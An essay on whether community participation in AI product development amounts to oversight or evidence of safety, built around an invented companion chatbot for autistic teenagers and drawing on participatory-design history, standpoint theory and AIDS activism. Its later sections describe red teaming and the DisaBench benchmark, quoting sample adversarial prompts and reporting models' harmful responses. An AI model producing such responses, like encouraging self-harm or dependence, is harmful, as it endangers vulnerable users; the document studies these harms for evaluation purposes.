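# Community participation in AI product development: whether it is oversight and whether it is evidence of safety

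## The claim that participation makes a product safe

Community participation in AI product development means involving people from outside the development team, usually those the product will affect, in decisions about it. Their involvement can range from answering a researcher's questions to holding a veto over release. Companies and public bodies do this to build something people want, to honour a right to be heard, or to win acceptance. Some also cite it when asked whether the product is safe.

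Suppose a company sells autistic teenagers a companion chatbot, a program built to act as a friend. A parent asks what the chatbot does when a fourteen-year-old who has been typing to it for three hours mentions suicide. A school asks whether pupils come to depend on it. The company answers both by saying that autistic people helped design it.

The company is invented, but the parent and the school have reason to ask. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about teenagers' use of companion chatbots. The posters described comfort and a place to practise relationships, but also problematic attachment, emotional dependence and trouble at school. They felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged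 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot feels like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help.

The company's answer may be true and still mean very little. Co-design usually means designing a product jointly with its intended users, and *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as cooperation throughout the design process. But much shorter encounters are also called co-design. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) reports one online session of about 90 minutes with five autistic adults, all of them men and all unpaid. The researchers were open about these limits. Their team included an autistic researcher, and they recommend that later work include women and gender-diverse adults. But a manufacturer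 could build a product on that session and accurately state that autistic people had helped design it, even though nobody under 18 had taken part.

### Who took part

"Autistic people" doesn't specify who these people were or what they could know. A user, in this case, is a teenager with an account. A community member is anyone the product benefits or harms, whether or not they use it. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023) gives policing technology as a case where the people most affected are often not the users. This is also true, to a lesser degree, of the chatbot, since an autistic classmate who loses a friend to it may never have opened the app.

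A person with lived experience has lived with the condition or situation that the product addresses. The World Health Organization's *Meaningful engagement of people with lived experience* treats such experience as a form of expertise, but that expertise is limited to what the person has lived through. An autistic man of forty knows what it was like to be an autistic fifteen-year-old, but not what it is like to be one with an AI companion always available on his phone.

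An advocate speaks publicly for a group, with or without belonging to it, so a non-autistic parent who runs a charity can be one. *Ethical Advocacy Across the Autism Spectrum* (2020) uses the term "partial representation" for advocates who claim to speak for a whole group while engaging with only part of it. A professional expert has training or practice in a relevant field, such as clinical psychology or speech therapy. One person can have several of these roles. For example, an autistic psychologist who campaigns for autistic people is a member of the group, an advocate and a professional expert.

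Two studies of chatbot conversations suggest that these people cannot stand in for one another. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) asked 11 autistic adults to put questions about their own difficulties at work to two chat partners, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and a person posing as one. Nine of the 11 preferred the real chatbot and wanted to keep using it. The researchers then showed the answers to a counsellor who coaches neurodivergent job-seekers. She valued how accessible this help was, but found that the chatbot made ungrounded assumptions and tended to presume that its user was not autistic, and she worried that participants were accepting harmful advice. With 11 participants, one coach and no follow-up on how the advice turned out, the study cannot show who was right. It does show that a company would have heard praise or a list of problems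 depending on whether it asked only the users or only the coach.

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a different sort of disagreement, between parents and professionals. Eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology read excerpts from real conversations between young people and characters on Character.ai, a companion platform. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as they saw one alarming thing, such as a mention of suicide. The professionals cared more about how a conversation developed, such as whether self-harm kept coming up or whether a young person relied on the character for weeks. A safety filter based on the parents' judgement would go off early and often, while one based on the professionals' judgement would have to keep track of what was said earlier. The young people who had donated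 the conversations did not rate them, so the comparison leaves out their view of what was dangerous.

### What would count as oversight

The parent and the school might also be asking whether anyone is watching the company. Oversight is scrutiny by people who are independent of the developer and have access to the facts, a standard to judge by, and the power to make the developer respond.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who can put pressure on them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require that evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. This requirement guards against commercial pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that in other high-risk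 industries, separating the people who assess risk from the people who make decisions helps to keep business pressure from overriding safety, and reports that most AI providers have documented no equivalent.

For the chatbot, access would mean conversation logs, incident records and the freedom to test the product at length. A standard is a requirement set before the scrutiny begins. For example, the chatbot might be required to offer a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide, however long the conversation has run. Without a standard, scrutiny produces opinions that the developer can weigh against other opinions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier's core job as checking a product against specified requirements and issuing the finding whether or not it is favourable.

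Power is the part of oversight most easily left out. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another. The second party can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences can follow, though it need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure to a parliament that can. Bovens was writing about the European Commission, which had proposed to become more accountable by consulting more widely. He thought this confused consultation with accountability, because consultation feeds views into a decision beforehand, whereas accountability examines conduct afterwards. He writes that consultation and participation "lack the element of justification, judgement and consequences."

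The chatbot company might offer three things in place of oversight that are easy to mistake for it. It might have a standing advisory body, whose advice it may decline. It might do user research, but the company picks the questions, and according to Data & Society they are most often about whether a product is easy to use. Or it might get an endorsement from a well-known autistic advocate, who lends their reputation to the product but may never have seen a log. Any of these could be sincere and useful, but none obliges the company to answer for anything.

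Participation can be a safeguard, meaning anything that lowers the chance or severity of harm, without being oversight. An autistic tester who notices that the chatbot treats a blunt message as an angry one, and gets this fixed, has made the product better, whatever her formal powers. So has a group that does red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its faults. Autistic teenagers could in principle hold real oversight powers too, but a parent can't conclude from "helped to design it" that they were given any.

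### From "they took part" to "it is safe"

The company also answered the parent's question about what the chatbot does by describing who had taken part in developing it. The question called for outcome evidence, which covers how a product behaves and includes test results and incident records. The company offered process evidence, which covers how a product was made, including whom the developer consulted, how often, and what it paid them.

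People close to the subject tend to want both participation and evidence about outcomes. Noah Weinberger, an autistic advocate and AI policy researcher, proposes standing councils of young and neurodivergent people, who would be paid, trained and briefed before major launches. Weinberger (2025), in *As AI Companions Reshape Teen Life, Neurodivergent Youth Deserve a Voice*, also wants companies to report on outcomes by publishing where their safety filters weaken in long chats and how often their companions refer users to a crisis line. Catherine Lord, a clinical psychologist who specialises in autism, told Scientific American in *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* that AI products for autistic users should have to pass rigorous human trials, as new drugs do.

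Process evidence may still give an outsider some reason for confidence, but it bears on the product's behaviour only through a series of further assumptions. Spelled out, the inference from participation to safety has five premises:

1. Real role: people from the affected community had a real role in making the product.
2. Recognition of harms: they could recognise the harms that matter.
3. Representation: they spoke for others whom the product will affect.
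4. Influence: what they said changed the product.
5. Lasting effect: the changes worked, and the product in use is still the one they examined.

The argument needs all of these premises, and for the chatbot any one could fail while the rest held. The company may have asked participants only to choose between two avatars, which gave them no real role. They may have had a real role but tried the chatbot for only twenty minutes at a time, although the dependence that worries the school takes months to develop. They may have recognised every harm to talkative men in their thirties but missed the harms to a thirteen-year-old girl. Or they may have described her situation accurately in a report that the company ignored.

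Lasting effect is the least obvious of the five, and for software perhaps the least secure. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about an AI product should apply only to the version, users and conditions that the evaluators examined, and must be reviewed when the model is updated. They are writing about formal verification by licensed experts. If such a finding lapses with an update, an impression from a design workshop surely does too. A company that rents its language model from a larger firm may find that its chatbot's manner has changed even though the company did not change its own product.

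The premise about recognising harms is also ambiguous. If it means that participants could recognise every serious harm, then the five premises together do support the conclusion that the product is safe, but hardly any group of people, professional or otherwise, could recognise them all. The premise is far more believable if it means that participants could recognise some serious harms, but then it supports only the conclusion that the product is safer in those respects than it would otherwise have been. That improvement is worth having, but it does not answer the parent's question.

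Listeners may conclude from the company's answer that concerns about oversight have been dealt with and that the product is safe, but neither conclusion implies the other. An outside inspector with full access and the power to stop sales would provide real oversight, but might test only short conversations and pass a chatbot that is dangerous in long ones. Conversely, a cautious company might sell a chatbot that only helps with homework timetables, test it well, and harm nobody, without any outsider examining it. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own testing is enough for some uses. They note that the same model might warrant independent evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when somebody uses it to draft emails. Still, the families of the cautious company's customers would have no way to tell it from a careless one.

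The five premises concern safety, and all five could be true without any oversight. The company could voluntarily invite the right people, listen to them and make the changes correctly, then choose not to the following year.

### Where the practice comes from

Participatory design, the ancestor of most of these practices, began in Norway in the early 1970s, when the Iron and Metal Workers' Union and the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard set out to give workers more influence over the computer systems introduced at work. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, repeat three reasons for involving users that two researchers had given by 1977: to improve the knowledge on which designers build a system, to give people realistic expectations and reduce their resistance to change, and to increase democracy at work. None of these is safety, though better knowledge might improve it.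 The workers also had legal and contractual backing that few participants in AI projects have. A Norwegian law of 1977 called for their participation in design, and Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, stress that labour agreements guaranteed them significant control over the outcome. Even so, the results were mixed. In the UTOPIA project of 1981 to 1984, researchers and the Nordic Graphical Union designed newspaper page make-up software together. Bjerknes and Bratteteig judge that the project served skilled graphical workers at the expense of the women who worked beside them as typists. The vendor ran short of capital after trials at a few newspapers, and by their account the system never went into use.

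The disability movement demanded participation as a right. Its slogan "Nothing about us without us", an old Central European political motto that entered English-speaking disability activism in the 1990s, means that nobody should decide policy for disabled people without their full and direct participation. The United Nations committee that interprets the disability rights convention asks governments to involve disabled people through their own representative organisations, and gives their lived experience as one reason. Weinberger applies the slogan to AI companions. By 2023, interest in participation had grown fast enough across AI for Delgado and colleagues to describe a "participatory turn". They examined 80 research papers that presented their approach as participatory, interviewed 12 of the authors, and found that most projects consulted people on particular details without empowering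 them to make the main design decisions. Planners have long been concerned about this gap, and Sherry Arnstein's ladder ranks forms of participation by the power they confer. Critics of AI projects now use the term "participation-washing" when a developer presents weak or inconsequential involvement as a real say. Organisers of a symposium on participatory AI before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 expected 30 or 40 submissions and received more than 120. They ran it with volunteers on less than $5,000, and *The Participatory Turn* (Davies and Tennison, 2025) concedes that such work remained at the margins of how companies and governments decide about AI.

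## The roles people play and how much say each gives them

The first premise is that people from the affected community had a real role in making the product. A teenager whose forum posts went into a language model's training data took part, and so did a charity that owns the model. They differ in what they could decide, at which stage, and what the developer could ignore.

An AI project usually begins with problem formulation, when somebody decides whether to build anything and what to build. Developers then collect data, choose and train a model, design a product around it, evaluate the product, deploy it and govern its use. The table places eight roles in that process, ordered from the least say to the most, using the companion chatbot as the example.

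| Role | What the person does | Usual stage | What the developer may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data or labels | Writes text that the model learns from, or marks its answers as good or bad | Data collection, training | Any view about what the data is for |
| Interviewee | Describes needs, habits and worries | Problem formulation, early design | Anything the person says |
| Tester | Tries a prototype and reports what confuses or upsets them | Evaluation | Any finding, and any doubt about the product's purpose |
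| Red-teamer | Tries to make the chatbot do harm, such as encouraging self-harm | Evaluation, before or after release | The faults found, and dangers outside the assigned task |
| Co-designer | Sketches and revises features with the developer | Design | Ideas that cost too much, and usually views about the model |
| Adviser | Comments on plans, sometimes including the launch | Any | The advice |
| Holder of a veto | Can block certain decisions | Whichever stage the veto covers | Objections to anything else |
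| Owner | Sets the purpose, hires the builders and decides on release | All | Nothing, so long as the builders answer to the owner |

The order is only approximate. A co-designer whose sketch ends up in the product may change more than an adviser whose letters go unanswered.

### Data, answers and tests

Many of the people in the first row do not know that they have a role in AI development. ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million pictures, laid the foundation for most modern image recognition. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs, which researchers gathered from the open web. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries then helped to filter and check them. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) argues that the photographers and the workers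 all participate in every product built on the collection, as does anyone who has sorted pictures to prove to a website that they are human. Sloane and colleagues use the word this broadly to draw attention to what developers owe these people, who often give no consent and receive no pay. Birhane and colleagues hold that people participate only if they know they are doing so. The stricter view suits the first premise better, because someone who has never heard of the chatbot cannot warn anybody about it.

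People who knowingly label data can have a large effect on a model while having almost no say over it. *Participatory AI* (2025) compares projects in fields including manufacturing, agriculture and education. Users typically helped to identify the problem and design the interface, while researchers chose the type of model, the training procedure and the training goal. The education project was a partial exception, because students' annotations directly shaped how the model was specialised. But annotators normally apply categories that someone else wrote. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) warns that the balance of power needs particular attention when participation means annotation. An autistic teenager paid to mark a chatbot's replies as "supportive" or "unsupportive" might influence thousands of later conversations, yet have no way to point out that a supportive reply can also encourage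 dependence.

An interviewee can point this out if the interviewer's question leaves room for it. The developer then decides what to do with the answer, and has to make a choice when answers conflict. *The urban right to AI* (2026) includes the PRISM dataset among its examples of participatory AI. For this dataset, researchers surveyed people internationally and documented disagreement across cultures about the standards an AI system should follow. A survey can reveal such a disagreement, but the respondents have no part in settling it.

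Testers and red-teamers, unlike most interviewees, work with the product itself. A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm has produced evidence that is hard to dispute, whatever her formal standing. But the company decides how long she can test, which version she sees and whether her finding delays the launch.

### Co-designers and advisers

Delgado and colleagues distinguish co-design from participatory design, which aims to challenge the balance of power between designers and everyone else. Co-design is closely related but usually lacks this political aim and focuses more on a particular product, so calling a process co-design does not guarantee that participants share control. They also report that critics use "pseudo-participation" for processes in which people only choose between, or comment on, options that somebody else has defined. The invented company's choice of two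 avatars would be an example.

Even a co-design process that gives participants a lot of say may exclude them from the decisions that matter most for safety. Co-designers might spend months on the chatbot's tone, its menus and the wording of its crisis message, while the developer alone decides that the model should learn from whichever replies keep users talking longest. In the manufacturing project in *Participatory AI*, the researchers stated that they alone had chosen the technical methods.

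An adviser may be able to comment on that decision, or on whether to sell the product to teenagers. The developer can still decline the advice, and companies have overruled their advisory bodies. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), written frameworks for AI governance emphasise documentation, impact assessments and monitoring, but rarely provide a mechanism linking what a community says to changes in the system.

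### Vetoes and ownership

Birhane and colleagues describe two language projects in which the speakers had far more control. Masakhane, an online community working on African languages, organised itself without a company in charge. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part in its machine translation work, moving between roles as they liked. Participants published their meeting agendas, voted on them, and had ways to object or veto. They collected the data, built models and judged the output. They also produced 46 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

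In the second project, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with outside companies, arguing that this would invite people with no connection to the language to shape its future.

The refusal matters because people who run a project do not necessarily control how others use the results. Birhane and colleagues note that companies could take the data and tools that Masakhane's members made and use them in products that bring the speakers little benefit. As owners of the project, the members controlled how they built their systems, while the Māori veto also covered later use.

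A community can write such a veto into a data licence, which sets the terms on which others may use its data. *Terms of Care* (2026) explored licensing with three disability organisations. It cautions that its findings may not hold for other communities or legal systems, and that AI tools for drafting licences could introduce errors or obscure what is legally at stake. A veto's wording determines what it covers, so a council of autistic teenagers might have the right to block the chatbot's launch but not an update the following month.

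### Three ways to judge a role

The best-known ranking of such roles is the eight-rung ladder in Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She based it on American programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, one of which she had worked on as the government's chief adviser on citizen participation. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are "non-participation", in which officials use committees and meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are "tokenism". People on these rungs can hear and be heard, and at placation they can sit on a board and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens gain power only at the sixth rung, partnership, where they negotiate with officials. At the seventh, delegated power, they have most of the seats or a veto, and at the eighth, citizen control, they run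 the programme.

By this standard, the chatbot's interviewees and testers are on the consultation rung, and its advisers are on the placation rung. An advisory committee could instead be on the lowest rung if the company set it up only to engineer support.

Arnstein's examples show that people need paid help to use the power they have. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application for federal money, and the city let them rewrite the part on participation. Their organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to review and negotiate every plan before it went to the city council, which kept the final say. A contract worth more than $20,000 a month paid for organisers, planners and technicians who worked for the residents. A youth council with a veto over the chatbot would have to trust the company's account of the conversation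 logs if it couldn't pay anyone to analyse them.

Participation on a low rung of Arnstein's ladder can still improve the result. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed their wage cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead of running the classes. Arnstein classifies this as consultation. Participation can therefore remove a safety fault even when the role is tokenistic by her definition.

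A method's name does not determine its rung on Arnstein's ladder. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) classified the methods that people in the AI industry had mentioned to them, putting participatory design and citizens' juries under citizen power, co-design under tokenism, and surveys under non-participation. But Arnstein had counted attitude surveys as consultation, a form of tokenism, and a citizens' jury has only advisory power if the company may reject its verdict. Arnstein also warned that the real world might have 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions.

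The political scientist Archon Fung thought the ladder a useful corrective to naive enthusiasm, but "obsolete and defective" as a tool of analysis. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, objected that it treats more power as always better, although in some settings a consultative role suits the public more than full control. If the purpose is to learn where a shoe pinches, to use John Dewey's example, the wearer need only complain to the shoemaker. Fung replaced the single scale with three questions:

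- **Who takes part?** A meeting may be open to everyone, which tends to attract wealthier and better educated people and those with strong views. Organisers can also recruit people who would otherwise stay away, draw names at random, or invite volunteers or paid representatives with a stake in the matter.
- **How do they communicate and decide?** They may only listen, state the preferences they came with, or learn about the subject and reconsider. Some groups go on to a joint decision by bargaining or by deliberation, and in others the experts decide.
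- **With what authority?** Taking part may affect only the participants themselves. It may influence officials through public opinion, or provide advice. At the top of the scale, participants govern jointly with officials or decide directly.

Suppose the chatbot company gives a veto to five autistic men in their thirties. They would be near the top of Arnstein's ladder, and only Fung's first question would reveal that the group included no teenagers or women. His second question distinguishes a poll in which teenagers say they would like a companion that is always available from a discussion in which they first hear about dependence and may change their minds. His third adds a kind of influence that has no rung on the ladder. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 could only make recommendations to Congress, but Fung thinks its main influence came from the public interest and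 support its report attracted. An advisory council has some of this influence if it is free to publish, but would lose it under a confidentiality agreement.

Fung's scale, however, omits committees that exist to manufacture consent, which Arnstein put on the bottom rung of her ladder. Both schemes cover only people invited to take part, so they leave out those whose photographs or clicks were used to build a model without their knowledge.

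Sloane and colleagues start with those people, whose unrecognised labour they call participation as work. They ask whether the people consented and were paid. Participation as consultation is short and episodic. Its organisers may choose the wrong people, and workshops that a city requires for planning permission can end up being held for show. Participation as justice means a long-term partnership that addresses the causes of harm, for example by creating ways to seek redress. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company selling AI products can easily offer this. Their scheme covers pay, consent and duration, which the other two schemes largely omit. It is less exact about how much authority participants have, since the company could pay a group of autistic teenagers fairly for five years and still make every decision itself.

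Together, the three schemes make the charge of participation-washing more precise by showing that involvement can be weak, extractive or inconsequential. Weak involvement is what Arnstein called tokenism. Extractive involvement takes people's work or knowledge without consent or a fair return, and inconsequential involvement leaves every decision as it would have been anyway. Participation-washing is describing such involvement as more than it was. A company that writes "twelve teenagers tested our chatbot for an hour" has described a weak role honestly, but it would be participation-washing to call the chatbot "built by the autistic community" because of that same test.

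Participation can be recorded in detail and still have no effect. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, read 22 documents about three American public-sector systems, one used in child welfare and two in police surveillance. They argue that agencies record what fits their forms, such as attendance and coded feedback, and filter out the objections that would constrain them most, including demands not to deploy the system at all. In Detroit, they found a fully documented participation process that changed nothing. They chose the cases to illustrate different versions of the problem, so their study cannot show how common it is. But it gives a reason to ask whether anyone told the chatbot company to drop the product, and whether this was recorded in its minutes.

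### What projects and companies do in practice

The largest collection of cases here is an online atlas of 131 projects. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, included a project only if public documents described a way for affected people, community representatives or frontline practitioners to influence decisions. Six types account for 102 of the projects: community-led (39), co-design (26), participatory governance (22), public consultation (6), participatory audit (6) and co-governance (3).

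He also coded the stages at which people took part, counting a project once for each stage it listed. Participation occurred at problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72, evaluation in 57, data collection in 37, deployment in 33, design in 24, model training in only 16 and model development in nine. Outsiders helped define problems and evaluate results much more often than they helped build the model. This gap is serious for a companion chatbot, because training can make it tend to agree with whatever the user says.

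Mushkani says the atlas is not a census. It incorporates an earlier academic collection of 95 projects, and he searched mainly in English and German. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. The atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, and it excludes user testing that gives people no influence over decisions. It therefore does not show that about 30% of participatory AI is community-led, or that companies work in this way.

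Evidence from companies is thinner and much less encouraging. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners in commercial AI labs and three outside experts. Most interviewees were already interested in participation, yet they tended to list methods they had heard of rather than used. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally subject experts rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in the labs gave participants no power to decide. One practitioner had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Participation was also difficult because a general-purpose model has no particular use for people to picture. One interviewee recalled a public discussion of the benefits and harms of AI models that lacked focus and was not useful to the company.

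In a larger study, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compare what companies do with what others hope participation will achieve. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, leaving out any written by companies, and found five expected benefits. Of the 29 organisations, 26 wanted participation to rebalance decision-making power, 26 to improve developers' understanding of the setting a system will operate in, 22 to help anticipate risks, 16 to build public understanding and trust, and 15 to allow public scrutiny and monitoring.

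They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. The most common reasons for involving people were to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), make the product more usable (48%) and meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say. The main methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), and most interviewees said that outsiders came in late, once there was something to show them. None of the ten described setting a system's objectives with its intended users or other people it would affect.

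Developers mostly consulted people who might use the product. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases. While 32% of respondents said that their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% involved any such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Kallina and colleagues also found no significant evidence that developers were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it. That test is weak for the general public, because only about five of the 130 respondents involved them, but the low rates of involvement do not depend on the test.

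The sample was mostly male and based in the UK. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who favour it, and practice elsewhere may be even weaker. When a company says that people took part but gives no details, the safest guess is that some users tried a prototype.

This can still reveal faults, and Kallina and colleagues judged that current practice contributes moderately to anticipating risks. They limited that judgement to the groups a company earns money from and to harms that could lose it money or damage its reputation. One interviewee identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management. The interviewee said the managers cared only about the harm to the company's reputation, and described their attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

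## What people with lived experience can detect, and what they cannot

A person with a real role in developing a product makes it safer only if they can recognise what might go wrong. The best-known argument that people from the affected community can do this comes from standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed in the 1970s from the Marxist idea that workers are better placed than owners to understand capitalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists three main claims: what people can know depends partly on their position in society; people in marginalised positions more easily notice certain things and ask certain questions; and research, especially research on power, should therefore start from their lives.

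Terri Elliot describes two people approaching a building, in an example repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One walks up and sees the entrance, while the other arrives in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs and no ramp. An architect who can walk could easily confirm that the ramp is missing but may never think to check, whereas the wheelchair user can't avoid noticing. Similarly, an autistic teenager might notice that a companion chatbot keeps advising her to make more eye contact.

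Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, describe two common criticisms of the theory: that it treats everyone in an oppressed group as essentially alike, and that it credits them with superior insight merely because they are oppressed. Defenders reply that social position offers only the potential for insight. The philosopher Sandra Harding distinguishes a perspective, which anyone can have by opening their eyes, from a standpoint, which a group has to achieve through political struggle. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* compares this process to training in a field. Outsiders can also go through it, and Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, holds that men can achieve a feminist standpoint.

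Milanovich reports that the philosopher Bright has recently challenged the idea that a standpoint must be achieved. But she points out that the original theorists never wanted anyone to accept marginalised people's beliefs uncritically, because a dominant ideology can distort those beliefs too.

If Harding is right, being autistic does not by itself qualify someone to find a chatbot's faults. In Jang and colleagues' study, the job coach, rather than the autistic participants, complained that the chatbot responded as if its user were not autistic. The autistic participants may have cared more about other things, but a company could not have counted on them to raise the problem.

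### What AIDS activists knew and what they had to learn

*Impure Science* (Epstein 1996) traces how American activists acquired this kind of insight into trials of AIDS drugs. In the late 1980s, many patients saw the trials as a way to get unapproved drugs. Investigators wanted clean data, so they often turned away people who were taking other medicines or had taken them before. The activist Jim Eigo told a meeting of trial specialists in 1990 that one New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of the drug ddI and found only three who qualified. Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an eye infection, could not join a trial because he had already tried another drug for the infection. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later.

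Activists knew why patients broke a trial's rules and which trials patients would be willing to join. Investigators tended to regard patients who broke the rules as bad subjects. Anthony Fauci, whose federal institute sponsored many of the trials, said that activists probably had "a better feel for what a workable trial was than the investigators".

This knowledge became far more useful once the activists learned some statistics. They wanted patients to be able to take other medicines during a trial. The biostatistician David Byar confirmed that this would not undermine the results if researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, because chance would then spread the other medicines fairly evenly across the groups. Together, activists and statisticians won broader entry criteria, more varied participants and permission to take other medicines. Some statisticians had argued for such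 changes for years, and cancer trials already included many of them. So the activists contributed political pressure as well as knowledge, and it is hard to say how much each achieved.

Learning also changed the activists' minds about placebos. They had campaigned against giving them to people with a deadly disease, but Byar argued that a placebo was sometimes the quickest way to get a meaningful answer. By 1991 Eigo, who had once seen no need for placebos, accepted them in short trials that could settle an important question quickly. After a year-long campaign, 22 community representatives also received regular seats on the committees of the federal trial network, where they could follow such arguments firsthand.

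The activists later split over a question that experience of the disease could not settle. The Food and Drug Administration had begun to approve AIDS drugs early, based on surrogate markers, which are laboratory measurements that researchers hope will predict illness and death. One example is the number of CD4 immune cells in a patient's blood. Activists had pressed for this policy, but by 1994 the Treatment Action Group in New York seriously doubted that CD4 counts predicted these outcomes. It wanted trials with as many as 5,000 people to find out whether the next drugs kept patients alive. Groups in San Francisco replied that patients needed options immediately. Many members of the New York group had HIV, and one San Francisco activist pointed out that she answered hotline calls from people who wanted the drugs.

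They were arguing partly about how much uncertainty to accept, and patients had a better claim than anyone to decide that. But whether a drug prolonged life was a question of fact, and not even a specialist could answer it from impressions. According to the activist Mark Harrington, a drug company doctor had told his group that a leading researcher could almost pick out the patients on a two-drug combination by their behaviour. A later trial found no clear overall benefit from that combination. An international trial of another drug, ritonavir, was more decisive. Among 1,090 AIDS patients, 4.8% of those given ritonavir died, compared with 8.4% of those given a placebo, a difference no individual patient could have noticed.

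### What people notice about language models

The activists' strongest contribution was about the circumstances in which patients lived, and something similar seems to be true of community participation in AI. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists, who use their own experience of mental illness or addiction to support others, and 10 people who use such services. The groups read comic strips about a proposed language model that would recommend services, and discussed what could go wrong.

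Peer specialists expected the model to suggest services in another town that no bus reaches, or to assume that everybody has a phone. One said that advice to sleep for eight hours is no use to someone worried about where they will sleep that night. Another warned that a system which automatically calls the police in a crisis could endanger the person asking for help. They also expected clients to blame their peer specialist for a bad recommendation and stop trusting them, a harm that nobody could find by reading the model's answers alone.

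These are predictions, because the participants did not use a working version of the proposed system. The researchers also gave them some examples of risks to aid discussion. But a developer could check several of the predictions with little effort by describing a homeless client to a model and reading what it recommends.

Developers do not always think of such tests. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate collections of prompts for red teaming. They concluded that when practitioners think about risk, they tend to overlook who is using a model and in what setting. Red teaming grew out of military and security exercises against hostile attackers, so practitioners can easily forget the person who asks an innocent question and gets a dangerous answer.

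Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, tried to fill this gap for disability. The three, who work at Microsoft, built their benchmark with disabled people and red-teaming specialists. More than 100 disabled people, recruited through a disability employee network, attended five one-hour online workshops. They described harms from their own use of AI and ways to provoke those harms. Five more working sessions helped refine the material into twelve categories, including physically dangerous advice, stereotyping, pity, and "erasure", or ignoring a disability when it is relevant.

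Disabled contributors could effectively veto a proposed category of harm by not recognising it as meaningful. But they could not ensure that a category was included, because each one also had to be observable in a model's output. That condition would be hard to meet for a harm that develops over months of conversation.

The finished benchmark has 175 prompts. Of these, 94 are adversarial, such as a request for reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote. The other 81 are benign questions that someone might ask in good faith. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a blind person asks how to cook a fried egg and receives instructions from a model to touch the hot pan to check whether the egg is done. In another benign prompt, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside, and a complete and accurate list would make that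 fear worse.

The team gave every prompt to three models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's own Phi-4, and collected 525 responses. Four annotators with lived experience of disability shared the labelling, with two judging each response as harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it. Each pair's judgments were compared, and they agreed on 382 responses, 17.5% of which they called harmful. A fifth rater decided the remaining 143, which brought the harm rate for all 525 to 23.6%. Phi-4 had the lowest rate, at 16.0%, and Llama the highest, at 32.0%.

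Even benign prompts led to harmful responses 13.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues do not specify whether this figure includes the fifth rater's decisions. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

The annotators often disagreed with one another. Kim and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

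kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

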